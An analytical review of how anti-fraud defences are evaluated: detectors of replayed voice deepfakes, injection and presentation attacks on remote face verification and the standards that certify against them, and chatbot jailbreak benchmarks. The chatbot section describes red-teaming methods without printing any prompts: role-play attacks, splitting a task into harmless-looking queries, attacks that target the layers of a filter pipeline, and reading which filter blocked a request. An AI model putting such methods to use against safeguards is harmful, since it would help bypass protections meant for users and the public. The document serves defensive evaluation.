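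Such traces can be fragile, and different equipment damages them differently. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReplayFactor*, played one synthetic sentence through two loudspeakers and recorded both with the same phone. The two recordings had lost different parts of the sound above 4,000 Hz. Playback also affected the artefacts of some speech generators more than others.

Poor equipment seems to help an attacker who replays a deepfake. In ReplayDF, detection accuracy was lower for set-ups with worse sound, with a correlation of 0.42 between accuracy and listeners' ratings of quality. In the 2021 physical access track, attackers did better with good loudspeakers and microphones. The two results are compatible because the 2021 detectors had to detect playback, which good equipment hides, whereas those in ReplayDF had to detect synthetic speech, which bad equipment hides. A bank that runs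 both kinds of detector would therefore be harder to fool, though an attacker might still get past both with equipment of middling quality.

ReplayDF has no speaker verification stage, so it can't show how many of the poorest replays would still match the customer's voiceprint.

### Retraining with room responses

The obvious defence is to put echo into the training data. Müller and colleagues retrained their best detector on speech combined with room responses, and its EER on the replays fell from 18.2% to 11.09%. Its EER on the original files also fell, from 4.7% to 2.2%.

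The 11% is probably optimistic. The room responses came from the ReplayDF set-ups, so the detector had trained on the acoustics of the same loudspeakers and microphones used in the test. A real defender doesn't have the attacker's equipment. Even with this advantage, the detector missed between 24% and 43% of the replayed fakes, depending on the generator. This may be partly because a room response captures echo and the balance of frequencies, but not background noise or the distortion of a small loudspeaker at high volume.

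The variety of room responses used in training also matters. In the 2024 simulation, Luong and colleagues first retrained their detectors with 234 recorded room responses. One detector's EER on fakes with echo rose from 4.00% to 8.30%, probably because it had over-fitted to so few rooms. They then used software to turn the same 234 responses into 117,000 variants. After retraining on these, the detector's EER on fakes with echo fell to 2.53%, and it improved on the ordinary compressed fakes as well. This defence takes little effort and looks worth having. However, software had added the echo in both training and testing, so the result doesn't show how well the method works against a real loudspeaker.

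### EchoFake: training on real replays

A defender can also collect real replays and train on them. *EchoFake* (Zhang, Huang and Ren, 2025) describes a dataset built for this purpose, with 81,890 clips from 13,005 speakers. The clips fall into four classes: genuine speech, synthetic speech, and replays of each. The training replays cover 16 conditions, which combine two playback devices, two recording devices, two rooms and two distances. One test set reuses these conditions and the six speech generators from training. The "open" test set has new speakers, five new generators and four new replay conditions, with different devices in a larger room.

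| Detector trained on EchoFake | EER, familiar conditions (%) | EER, open set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | 3.95 | 21.13 |
| AASIST | 0.46 | 14.88 |
| Wav2Vec2 | 0.27 | 11.86 |

The near-perfect scores under familiar conditions poorly predicted performance on the open set. The best detector caught 97% of the replayed fakes in that set but only 68% of the replayed genuine speech, and it wrongly rejected 12% of the genuine clips that had not been replayed. Training on replays had largely solved the problem of cloned voices played through a loudspeaker. The remaining problem was mostly the older one of detecting replayed recordings of real speech.

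Including replays in the training data seems to have helped. When Zhang and colleagues removed them but kept the training set the same size, the average EER over six test collections rose by 1.5 to 6.2 points, depending on the detector.

EchoFake labels replayed genuine speech as an attack, whereas ReplayDF labels it as genuine. Either choice can be right, depending on the use. An honest bank customer has no reason to play a recording of their own voice into the phone, but a newsroom may receive a real speech that somebody filmed off a television. The choice changes the EER, so scores under the two rules aren't comparable. Selvarajan and colleagues list their detector's 7.74% on the open set beside the 11.86% in the table above, although they calculated their figure by counting replayed genuine speech as genuine.

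Their results for each class are more useful, because they show that a detector can do very well on files and still fail on replays. Across both EchoFake test sets, the company's detector caught 99.84% of the fakes as files but only 57.62% after playback, while accepting 99.37% of the replayed genuine speech. The pattern is almost the same as in ReplayDF, and it comes from a detector with an EER of 0.14% on ASVspoof 5. The detector's weakest result was 38.1%, for replays recorded through wired earbuds. Fakes from newer speech generators also tended to be harder to detect. For one of these generators, LLaSA, the detector caught 60.7% of all fakes, counting files and replays together. If it caught nearly all the files, and the two groups were about equal in size, it must have missed most of the replays.

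### New generators and new devices

EchoFake's open set changes speakers, generators and devices together, so it can't show which change makes detection worse. To separate the effects of generators and devices, He et al. built ReplayFake-CN, a Chinese dataset of 184,954 replayed fakes. It covers 22 speech generators and 90 device pairs, made from nine loudspeakers and ten recording devices, two of which are smart glasses. The researchers then held back some generators, some devices, or both, from training.

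They tested a standard detector and their own design, ReplayFactor, which learns two labels for every clip. One is whether a human or a machine produced the speech, and the other is whether somebody has played the clip through a loudspeaker. These labels roughly match the rows and columns of the first table in this section. The figures below are the share of replayed fakes that each detector classified correctly after training on the same data.

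| Not in the training data | Standard detector (%) | ReplayFactor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Generators | 93.97 | 96.95 |
| Devices | 82.59 | 83.00 |
| Generators and devices | 73.30 | 73.75 |

New devices did more harm than new generators, and the special design helped very little with new devices. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) treats fakes from unseen generation methods as a fundamental problem for speech detection in general. The ReplayFake-CN result doesn't contradict this, since 22 current generators may resemble one another more than a future one will resemble any of them. But it suggests that a defender who keeps adding new synthetic voices to the training data while always using the same loudspeaker is neglecting the larger weakness.

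Some of the errors may be harmless. The detectors had to choose among four classes, so labeling a replayed fake as an ordinary fake counts as an error, even though a bank would reject the call either way. This test also contains no genuine speech, so it cannot measure the false alarm rate.

On EchoFake's open set, ReplayFactor had an EER of 3.05%, against 11.86% for the best of the original detectors. A standard detector built on the same starting model reached 7.26%, so a good part of the gain came from using a better starting model. The improvement carried over poorly to other recordings. When He and colleagues ran the version trained on EchoFake on ReplayDF, its F1 score for replayed fakes was 40.32%, while the rival detectors scored between 14% and 26%. (F1 combines the share of a class that a detector finds with how often it is right when it names that class.) ReplayDF has more languages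 and far more device pairs than EchoFake, and the results don't show which difference matters more.

A Microsoft study, *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025), gives more encouraging evidence. Eighty people role-played honest and fraudulent calls to a call centre, using voice-cloning tools of their choice. Some of the fraudulent calls injected the fake voice into the phone and others played it through a loudspeaker. The replays in the training data came from only two phones and two loudspeakers, while the test calls used at least 16 types of phone and five types of loudspeaker. At a threshold that gave a 1% false-alarm rate, the team's preferred detector caught 88.2% of the injected fakes and 76.3% of the played ones.

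The detector caught just over three-quarters of the fakes played from a loudspeaker, much better than ReplayDF's results would suggest, especially on such varied equipment. But it still missed them about twice as often as injected fakes. Adding these injected and played calls to the training data helped more on the test calls than adding a much larger set of speech processed with neural codecs and similar software. The test calls are private, so other teams can't run their own detectors on them.

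Some of the newest public tests also leave out replays. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest on detecting fake speech after ordinary media processing. The final test had 102,726 clips from ten speech generators and several collections of real speech, covering six language varieties. Software applied a random series of changes to each clip, including trimmed silences, background music, compression and simulated dropouts. A free baseline trained on the 2019 logical access data had an EER of 42.6%, while the winner reached 5.10%. The team that led the practice round with 1.27% came second in the final with 5.67%, and another team rose from tenth to third.

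About a fifth of the RADAR clips had artificial room echo added, but none were played through a loudspeaker. The organisers acknowledge that simulation may not fully reflect real processing. They have published only overall scores so far, so readers can't tell how much difference the echo made. A good RADAR score is weak evidence that a detector can catch replayed deepfakes, given what happened to detectors trained on simulated rooms in 2019 and 2021.

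Developers have begun to train on existing replay data. *VeriSpoof* (Xiao and Dang, 2026) reports an EER of 2.14% over 14 public test sets, the best result for any detector with public weights. The 14 sets do not include ReplayDF or EchoFake. The detector was trained partly on ReplayDF, so that dataset can no longer serve as an unseen test for it.

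## Face verification: fakes shown to the camera and video inserted behind it

A bank that opens accounts online has to check that a new customer is the person in the passport. The customer usually photographs the passport and then films their own face with a phone or laptop. Software checks the passport, compares its photo with the face in the video, and looks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera. Some services automate the whole process, some send doubtful cases to a human reviewer, and some hold a live video call with an operator.

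An attacker can fool the camera with a presentation attack, using a mask, a printed photo or a screen, or bypass it with an injection attack. *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025) describes two ways to inject video. The attacker can give the service a false camera, such as a virtual camera (a program that the browser treats as a real camera) or an emulator (a program that imitates a phone on a computer). The attacker can also leave the real camera in place and replace its images on their way to the service, for example with an altered app.

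Injection is possible because the camera belongs to the customer, who may be the attacker. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* that an operating system can't confirm that a camera is genuine, and that someone who controls the device can easily register a fake camera.

### Why a detector of physical fakes can miss inserted video

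Many detectors of physical fakes look for traces of the object shown to the camera, such as the flatness of a photo or the pixel pattern of a screen. Carta writes that the best current systems easily detect a screen. An injected video bypasses the camera, so it carries no such traces and loses little or no image quality.

A real recording of the victim is the hardest case because, as with a stolen voice recording sent straight into a call, a detector that examines only the content has nothing to find. Xu and colleagues criticise single-image detectors for this reason, as they look for artefacts and never verify that the person is present. They consider such detectors suitable only for low-value transactions on trusted, secured devices.

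A service therefore needs evidence besides the picture itself. It can check whether the phone shows signs of tampering, whether the camera behaves like physical hardware, and whether anyone could have changed the video on its way to the server. It can also make an unpredictable request, such as asking the customer to turn their head left and then right. An old recording won't follow the instructions, but a live face swap can, because the attacker performs the movements and software replaces the face. Random requests still help because they push attackers towards live fakes, which tend to have more visible defects than those prepared in advance.

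### Separate standards for the two attacks

ISO/IEC 30107, the international standard for presentation attacks, covers only attacks at the capture device. In the tests described in Part 3, a laboratory shows the system physical fakes and genuine users, then reports two error rates. These are the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), called FAR in voice detection, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER), called FRR there. Laboratories calculate the APCER separately for each kind of fake, so that good results on paper photos can't hide poor results on masks. Part 3 sets no pass mark, and the attack levels on vendors' certificates come from the laboratories' own schemes.

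In November 2024 the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) published CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection*. It covers attacks that replace the biometric sample after capture and before the software extracts features from it. It excludes presentation testing, which uses fakes shown to the camera, and the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure elements (chips that protect keys). The second exclusion is awkward because cryptography is one of the main ways to protect a video stream. CEN approved the text provisionally for an initial three years.

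ISO/IEC is preparing an international version, ISO/IEC 25456, which it lists as a working draft. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored post for a testing laboratory, gives 2027 as the planned publication year. The first working draft, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), builds on the European text and has three levels of evaluation. Its figures may differ from those in CEN/TS 18099 and could still change.

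| Level | What the laboratory must try | Time | What the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No attacks; a statement of conformity is enough | Self-assessment, or two to three days at a laboratory | Attacks rated up to 19 points |
| Substantial | At least 10 kinds of fake and 2 ways of inserting them | 25 person-days | Attacks rated up to 39 points |
| High | At least 15 kinds of fake and 3 ways of inserting them | At least 30 person-days | Attacks rated 40 points or more as well |

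Testing starts from a "security target", a document that describes the product, the threats and the defences. The developer may write it, but the laboratory must validate it and also try attacks it doesn't list. Otherwise a developer could pass by leaving out the threats its product handles badly.

ISO/IEC has a separate project, *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, on testing deepfake detection in biometric systems. Deepfakes are a kind of content that an attacker can either show to the camera or insert behind it.

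### How an injection test reaches a verdict

The draft has evaluators rate the difficulty of successful attacks instead of using an error rate. An evaluator who gets an attack through once has discovered a vulnerability, and one who repeats it has exploited the vulnerability. The evaluator then scores the attack's difficulty based on time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment, access to the product, access to the victim's biometric data and the presence of a human overseer. Each factor gets two scores, one for devising the attack and one for repeating it.

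Suppose an expert needs three weeks to devise an attack and two days to repeat it. The attack requires specialised equipment and information that the developer shares only under a confidentiality agreement, and access to the product is moderately difficult. Under the draft's tables, devising the attack scores 17 points and repeating it scores 16. The total is 33 if photos of the victim from social media are good enough. If both phases require footage that the attacker can get only through direct contact with the victim, the total rises to 41.

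At the Substantial level, the product fails in the first case and passes in the second, where the successful attack becomes a "residual risk", although the software is equally weak in both. A pass therefore doesn't mean that every attack failed. Grading attacks by difficulty is still reasonable, since few fraudsters will spend weeks on one account. But an attack's difficulty rating can fall as tools improve, so a certificate may become out of date even if the product doesn't change.

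The only error rate in the draft is for how often the system rejects genuine users. The laboratory runs at least 300 genuine transactions and compares the share rejected with the figure in the security target. The draft recommends a maximum of 15%. For a system that also compares faces, the laboratory uses the false non-match rate, which here means the share of genuine users rejected by the whole system.

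It makes sense to report a rate for masks and a pass or fail for injection. How often a mask fools a camera depends on lighting, angle and luck, so a rate is informative. An injection method that works once will often work again, and an attacker can script it. But a buyer can't tell which defence is stronger by comparing an APCER of 2% with an injection pass.

Under the draft, the report must state the number of attack types, fakes and test volunteers, and the vulnerabilities the laboratory found. The developer decides whether to publish the report.

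### Rules, certificates and laboratories

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers both attacks in SP 800-63A-4, the identity-proofing volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). For remote face checks, the system must accept fewer than 7% of impostors' presentation attacks in tests that follow ISO/IEC 30107-3. For injection, NIST sets no such limit and instead requires these controls:

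- technical checks that the video comes from a genuine sensor, for example by detecting a virtual camera, an emulator or a jailbroken phone
- analysis of all submitted media for signs of forgery, by software that the provider has tested on both forged and genuine material
- authenticated, protected channels for all data exchanged during the check

Providers must document how often their forgery-detection software misses fakes and give those figures on request to organisations that rely on the checks. Authenticating the camera or verifying the device's integrity addresses the weakness most directly, but is only recommended. On video calls, staff must make random requests, such as asking the customer to move an object in front of their face.

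NIST points out that presentation attack detection gives some protection against injection, because the inserted fake still has to get past the detector. It also warns that this protection isn't enough for every case.

The Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against the guidelines, has turned the new requirements into criteria that assessors can check. It published the identity-proofing criteria in March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. Certificates under the previous revision remain valid, and their holders can wait until their next three-yearly assessment to switch. Until then, a service can hold a valid certificate without having been assessed under the new injection rules.

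ETSI, a European standards body, requires services that want the stricter of its identity-proofing grades to have an accredited laboratory test their injection detection at CEN's High level before the end of 2026, according to text quoted by FF News. Singal (2026), in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*, reports that the rules for qualified trust service providers, such as companies that issue legally recognised electronic signatures, cover presentation attacks, injection attacks and the accuracy of face matching.

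Commercial testing began before the deadline. The French laboratory CLR Labs launched its programme in October 2024 and issued the first certificate under the CEN text to a French vendor, according to Biometric Update's *Unissey first to receive Injection Attack Detection certification*. iBeta began injection testing in June 2026, up to the High level. By September, the number of qualified laboratories was growing, according to Mayhew (2026) in *Accredited testing lab options grow as IAD providers seek edge*. Carta directs CLR Labs, which sells these tests, and edits both the European and the international standards. His expertise is useful, but when he argues for standardised testing, he is also promoting his company's service.

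Most published results are vendors' announcements, and they can mean quite different things. Aware reported no successful bypass in 600 injections with 10 kinds of fake and four methods, according to ID Tech Wire (2026). iProov reported that a laboratory spent 40 days without finding a working way to insert video (Biometric Update, *iProov becomes first vendor to achieve Ingenium Level 4*). This is strong evidence that iProov protects the device and stream. But under the ISO/IEC draft, a laboratory that can't insert anything doesn't have to make the fakes, so such a result may show little about whether the product would recognise a deepfake if somebody later found a way to insert one.

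Nobody seems to have a reliable public count of injection attacks. Carta's slides cite increases of 783% in 2024, claimed by iProov, and 200% in 2023, claimed by Gartner, a consultancy. Neither figure means much without the starting number, and iProov sells defences against these attacks. A market report promoted by Biometric Update forecasts 122 million attempts in 2026 and 301 million in 2028, leading to more than 4 billion *checks* for injection a year. Another Biometric Update article, *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, gives the 4 billion as the number of *attacks*.

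### Presentation detectors in dim light and without staff

NIST also requires providers to assess biometric performance under conditions close to real use, including on the devices customers are likely to have. A study for the US Department of Homeland Security shows why. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial detectors on photos of 634 paid volunteers, taken with three phone models.

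The team photographed volunteers in three conditions: with staff guidance under office lighting, with staff guidance in near darkness (20 lux or less), and in good light with an app that took the photo automatically, without help from staff. The vendors had set their detectors to reject about 1% of genuine users. The team counted a detector as successful in a condition if it rejected fewer than 3% of them on every phone.

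| Genuine users rejected | Office light, with staff | Automatic capture | Low light, with staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors under 3% on all phones | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Typical detector, from a statistical model | 1.4% | 2.8% | 5.4% |
| Detector C, worst phone | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Detector D, worst phone | 0% | 21% | 7% |
| Detector G, worst phone | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Detectors C, D and G look identical in the office test, so a buyer who saw only that column would have no reason to prefer G. Results also varied by phone. In low light, detector C rejected 66% of users on the iPhone and 4% on the Samsung. In the statistical model, there was almost as much variation between phones as between vendors.

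The researchers can't attribute the doubled error rate to automatic capture alone. The light in the automatic test was warmer and came from a more frontal direction, and the app cropped faces differently on different phones. All of the volunteers completed that test, but only about half took part in the other two. The doubled error rate is therefore a result for the full set-up, which is what a customer at home gets. Howard and colleagues note that tests rarely include the full set-up.

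The researchers tested no attacks, so the study can't show whether a mask is more likely to succeed in the dark. But they suggest that if a company loosened the threshold to stop rejecting real customers in poor light, it would let in more fakes even in good light.

### Asking the camera to change its settings

Virtual-camera detection uses evidence from the device. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that tests the camera without analysing the face, from Verigram, a company in Kazakhstan that works on remote face checks. While the customer is in the browser, the service requests several picture heights and frame rates from the camera. It records the settings the camera reports, the settings it actually delivers and how long each change takes. Physical cameras usually need time to change settings, while virtual ones often change almost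 at once or report a change that hasn't happened.

The team collected 32,812 browser sessions, of which 2,812 used a virtual camera. Some of these showed still images or prepared videos, and others used live face swaps. They trained models on 60% of the sessions, tuned them on 20% and tested them on the rest. The models ranked a random real camera above a random virtual one more than 90% of the time, but their performance looks less impressive once one chooses a threshold.

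| Virtual cameras accepted | Real cameras rejected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

The last row rests on very little evidence, since a fifth of the attack sessions is about 562, and 0.1% of that is less than one session. But the first two rows show that this version couldn't be used on its own to decide whom to let in. If 100 of 10,000 sessions used virtual cameras, the most lenient of the three settings would catch 90 of them and reject about 1,445 real customers. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues write that the model kept false alarms low, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. They also say that training on more data noticeably improved the results, but give no figures.

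The mix of devices may have made the task easier than it looks. Attacks made up 225 of the 234 Linux sessions but only about 4% of the Android ones. The operating system's name wasn't one of the model's inputs, but cameras respond differently on different systems, so the model could have learned to treat Linux-like behaviour as a sign of an attack. It would then be more likely to flag genuine users on Linux and to miss attacks on Android.

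Kurmankhojayev and colleagues recommend the method as one layer among several, set leniently so that later checks can catch what it misses. This is sensible if the later checks look for something else, but if the only one is a detector of physical fakes, a genuine recording of the victim could pass both the method and the detector. The method also covers only virtual-camera software. An attacker who leaves the real camera running and overwrites its images would pass, because the camera would respond correctly to every request. The team thinks faking the responses would take more effort than it is worth, but did not test the method against an attacker who tried.

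### Whether a pass in one test predicts the other

Passing a presentation test is weak evidence that a system resists injection. Some defences work against both attacks, such as a random request to turn the head, which can expose a printed photo or an injected old video. But a detector can also score well by recognising paper and screens, which doesn't help when the attacker uses neither. The APCER alone doesn't show which ability produced the score.

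Passing an injection test is even weaker evidence that a system can detect masks. A perfect integrity check would establish that the video came from a real, untampered camera, but the person in front of it could still be wearing a mask. The ISO/IEC draft strongly recommends also testing complete systems against ISO/IEC 30107-3. Some vendors have done both, including ShareID (Liang, 2026, *ShareID secures high-level certification across PAD and IAD standards*).

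A buyer may care only whether the complete product stops an attack. iBeta takes this view in its injection tests, where either a dedicated detector or another security measure can stop the attack. That is the right way to test the product as delivered, but the result may depend on the platform. In Biometric Update's *Unissey upgrades biometric IAD certification from CLR Labs to High Level*, a Unissey executive explains that phone apps have deeper access to the operating system than web pages do. If an app passed because it could detect a tampered phone, its certificate would be little evidence that the same vendor's web version resists injection.

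A vendor could also, in principle, use a strict threshold for the mask test and a lenient one when the laboratory counts rejected customers in the injection test. Each certificate would be accurate, but the product customers use would not have both certified properties. A buyer can rule this out by asking whether both laboratories used the same version, platform and threshold, and by making the purchase conditional on seeing the full reports.

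## Chatbot safeguards: a benchmark of single typed prompts and a test of layered filters

A typed message takes a simpler route to a model than a phone call or a video. The characters usually reach the provider's computers unchanged, so sending test prompts from a file imitates this part of real use fairly well. But clean tests of chatbots tend to leave out other parts of real use, such as the filters and standing instructions around the model in a finished product, and attackers who try something else when their first attempt fails.

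Many of these tests concern jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to do something it would normally refuse. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) documents one such test in unusual detail. MLCommons is an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks.

### The same request, plain and disguised

The MLCommons test starts from "seeds", harmful requests in plain words. The testers send each seed to a model as it stands, then rewrite it with a known jailbreak technique and send it again. The model's settings, the definition of harm and the automated judge stay the same. The benchmark's main measure, the resilience gap, is the difference between two rates:

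RG = NVR(baseline) − NVR(attack)

The non-violating response rate (NVR) is the share of responses that the judge considers safe. A response is unsafe if it gives specific, usable help with the harmful act or treats the act as acceptable. For requests about privacy and sexual content, only specific, usable help counts as unsafe. A model that responds safely to 95% of the plain requests and 80% of the disguised ones has a gap of 15 percentage points.

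The test has 264 seeds, 24 for each of 11 kinds of hazard. To choose them, the team ran about 12,000 public prompts on 12 systems and kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two, preferring prompts that most systems handled safely. Two people then picked requests that were short, clear and easy to rewrite. This is a sensible way to find requests where a jailbreak could make a difference, but it means neither rate estimates how often ordinary users get harmful answers.

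The eight models are all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. Three have up to 31 billion parameters, and the other five are larger. The team picked them by download counts and left out closed models because the owners might keep the secret test prompts or forbid this kind of testing. They took 12 attacks from published research and other existing sources, then dropped one from the analysis because of a limitation in the automated judge.

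Overall, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under the remaining eleven attacks, an increase of 7.57 percentage points. The increase varied widely between hazards.

| Hazard | Unsafe, plain request (%) | Unsafe, under attack (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56 | 16.67 | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65 | 17.85 | 14.20 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06 | 22.66 | 8.60 |
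| Hate | 17.71 | 21.79 | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31 | 17.67 | −2.64 |
| All 11 hazards | 11.08 | 18.65 | 7.57 |

On plain requests, these models are about 13 times as likely to misbehave over sexual content as over violent crime, but under attack the two rates are almost the same. A buyer who saw only the plain-request results would miss this. Maple and colleagues explain that the requests models refuse most reliably also leave the most refusals for a jailbreak to overcome. A large gap between a model's plain-request and attack rates is therefore not always worse than a small one. A model that goes from 1% to 10% under attack has a larger gap than one that stays at 20%, but it is still safer.

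Each plain-request rate comes from only 192 responses (24 seeds on eight models), so the 1.56% for violent crimes represents three unsafe responses. The average over attacks also understates the risk, because an attacker would choose role-play and template attacks, which got unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, against 12% to 15% for attacks that mostly change the surface of the text. MLCommons is withholding each model's results by kind of attack until it can publish them with proper margins of error, so buyers can't yet see how a particular model does against role-play and template attacks.

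### How far to trust the judge

On responses that people had already labelled, the automated judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The second figure can't apply to the benchmark as a whole, where the reported unsafe rates are 11% and 19%. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses, and more of the unsafe ones, would flag at least 37.9% of any set of responses. The judge must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe responses on the benchmark, perhaps because more of the responses there were plain refusals. Readers therefore can't use the published error rates to correct the published scores.

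A judge's mistakes cancel out of the resilience gap only if they are equally common for plain and disguised requests. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 3% of safe responses to plain requests and 8% of safe responses to disguised ones. That difference alone would produce a gap of nearly five points in a model that responded equally safely to both. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the errors may not cancel out. They say the unsafe rates aren't precise estimates, but consider the judge stable enough to grade models relative to one another.

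### Models that did better under attack

Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses to disguised requests than to plain ones. The benchmark's results are compatible with several explanations from Maple and colleagues:

- The model failed to decode or follow the disguised request, and gave a harmless answer by accident.
- The judge failed to understand an obscured response and marked it as safe.
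- The model recognised the jailbreak and refused.

The first explanation seems the least likely for these three models, since larger models are usually better at following strange instructions. Under the third, a model may detect the harmful request despite the disguise, or it may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a known jailbreak, even if the request inside is harmless. Either would stop the attacks in the test, but refusing whatever looks like a known jailbreak might not help against an unfamiliar one. A tester could check for this by disguising harmless requests in the same way and counting the refusals.

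The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged roughly zero. Maple and colleagues call the difference preliminary. The attacks may also have suited small models better, since the team chose each attack's settings by trying them on three older models, two of them small. One of those two, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also among the eight models in the final test, and the team warns that its gap may be too high as a result.

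*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) provides direct evidence that a negative gap can coexist with very weak safeguards. DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocked every direct request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but three targeted attacks succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every area. One of these attacks needed only an ordinary user's access and about 15 minutes of work, and it reused a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model.

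That attacker had no more access than the MLCommons threat model allows. The two tests used different requests and judges. MLCommons also keeps its attacks secret, so outsiders can't check whether it tried anything similar. But the comparison shows that a score against eleven attacks doesn't measure how well a system would resist everyone who can type a message.

### Which claims the benchmark supports

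The attacker in the MLCommons threat model can send one text message and read the reply, with no inside knowledge of the system. The benchmark leaves out:

- conversations of several turns
- images and sound
- systems that use tools or act as agents
- attempts to extract the operator's hidden instructions
- poisoned data and other attacks on training
- changes to the model's weights, or access to its internal workings

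Maple and colleagues helpfully state these limits near the start of their paper, so a reader can quickly compare the test with an intended use. The exclusion of changed weights matters especially because all eight models are open-weight. Someone who downloads one can retrain it to stop refusing, and then doesn't need a jailbreak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the limits on safeguarding open-weight models as fundamental.

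A test of single messages can miss attacks even when the attacker only types. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who split a dangerous task into many small requests and send them as separate queries. Each request looks harmless, so a model could answer all of them and still get a perfect score on a benchmark that judges responses one at a time. A defence would have to connect requests over time, which is usually done by the provider's monitoring system rather than the model.

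The benchmark can show that one model's safety behaviour degraded less than another's under these eleven attacks. That helps a company choose a model to build on, provided that the difference is large. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, had a gap of 3.3 points. For a model with an 11% unsafe rate on 264 plain requests, the margin of error on that rate alone is nearly four points. Using the same seeds in both conditions reduces the uncertainty in the gap somewhat, but a difference of a few points between two models may be due to chance.

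The score doesn't show whether a chatbot built on the model is safe. A finished chatbot may have filters that catch what the model lets through. MLCommons can run the same benchmark on such "guardrailed" systems and expects them to do better, but the eight entries in this release are models.

### Testing the whole pipeline

Xin, Chen and colleagues point out in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* that many earlier jailbreak studies also tested models by themselves, although deployed systems usually have content filters. In a typical pipeline, a harmful request has to get past an input filter that reads the user's message, the model itself, and an output filter that checks the model's response before the user sees it.

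McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, built a pipeline of this kind around Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, and then attacked it. They describe an attacker's access in two parts. The first is how well the attacker can see inside each component. With white-box access, the attacker has its weights, and with black-box access, only its decision to accept or reject. The second is how far the attacker can separate the components:

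| Access to the pipeline | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Separable | Test each component by itself |
| Semi-separable | Test only the whole pipeline, but see which component blocked a request |
| Inseparable | Test only the whole pipeline, and see only whether it answered |

This belongs to the part of a threat model that covers what the attacker can observe, which is easy to forget. If two companies ran identical filters, the one whose error messages revealed which filter had blocked a request would be easier to attack. The weakness McKenzie and colleagues tested also existed in a deployed product. At the time, the programming interface for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 disclosed which component had blocked a request.

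The team first tried three existing attacks that did not account for the filters. The strongest had a 0% success rate against the best pipeline on ClearHarm, a set of requests whose answers could cause severe harm. The team then designed an attack aimed at the pipeline's layers, assuming black-box, semi-separable access. It succeeded on 71% of the same requests against the same pipeline.

A second version of the new attack reached 33%. The researchers prepared it on a stand-in pipeline that they fully controlled, then used it on the real target. The scenario assumes that an attacker can query the target only as a whole, but to save time the researchers chose their best candidates by testing them on the target's individual components. The 33% therefore came with a little more access than the scenario allows, though they think the attack would also work without it.

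Each request got 40 tries and counted as a success if any of them worked, for both the old attack and the new one. The 71% is also the result for the best of four versions of the attack. But the conditions favoured the defender in one respect, because the team had set the filters to block 15% of harmless requests, which they consider impractically strict for most products. The filters gave some protection even against the new attack, since the model was even easier to break without them.

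The 0% result shows that the pipeline would stop people who copy an existing attack, and they probably far outnumber skilled attackers. The 71% result shows what could happen if somebody studied the pipeline. A 0% score can also have more than one cause, and *The Same Zero: Why Identical ASR Can Imply Different Guarantees* (2026) applies this point to tool-using agents.

### Whether more layers help

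*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) reports that adding layers helps, but by less than a test with fixed prompts suggests. The study counted how many of 100 harmful behaviours the attacker could elicit from a Qwen model.

| Attacker | No defence | Layered defence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack prompts | 33 | 11 |
| Repeated attack without seeing the replies | 70 | 41 |
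| Adaptive attack | 72 | 48 |

The layered filters stopped two-thirds of the fixed prompts that would otherwise have succeeded, but only one-third of the adaptive attacks. Adaptive attacks on the defended model also succeeded more often than fixed prompts on the undefended model, so a test that compared defences using only fixed prompts would badly underestimate the remaining risk. It would still have ranked the defences correctly, since their order stayed the same under adaptive attack.

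Seeing the replies gave the attacker only two more successes here against the undefended model and seven more against the layered one. Most of the increase came earlier, when the attacker stopped relying on fixed prompts. So hiding information from attackers, as McKenzie and colleagues recommend, is worthwhile but may not achieve much by itself.

The layered defence also made the model refuse more safe requests, which the study measured with 250 prompts written to resemble harmful ones. For each percentage point increase in these false refusals, attack success fell by 2.9 points. A much simpler defence, which reminds the model to behave responsibly, reduced attack success by 11.7 points for each point of false refusals, but the layered defence stopped more attacks in total.

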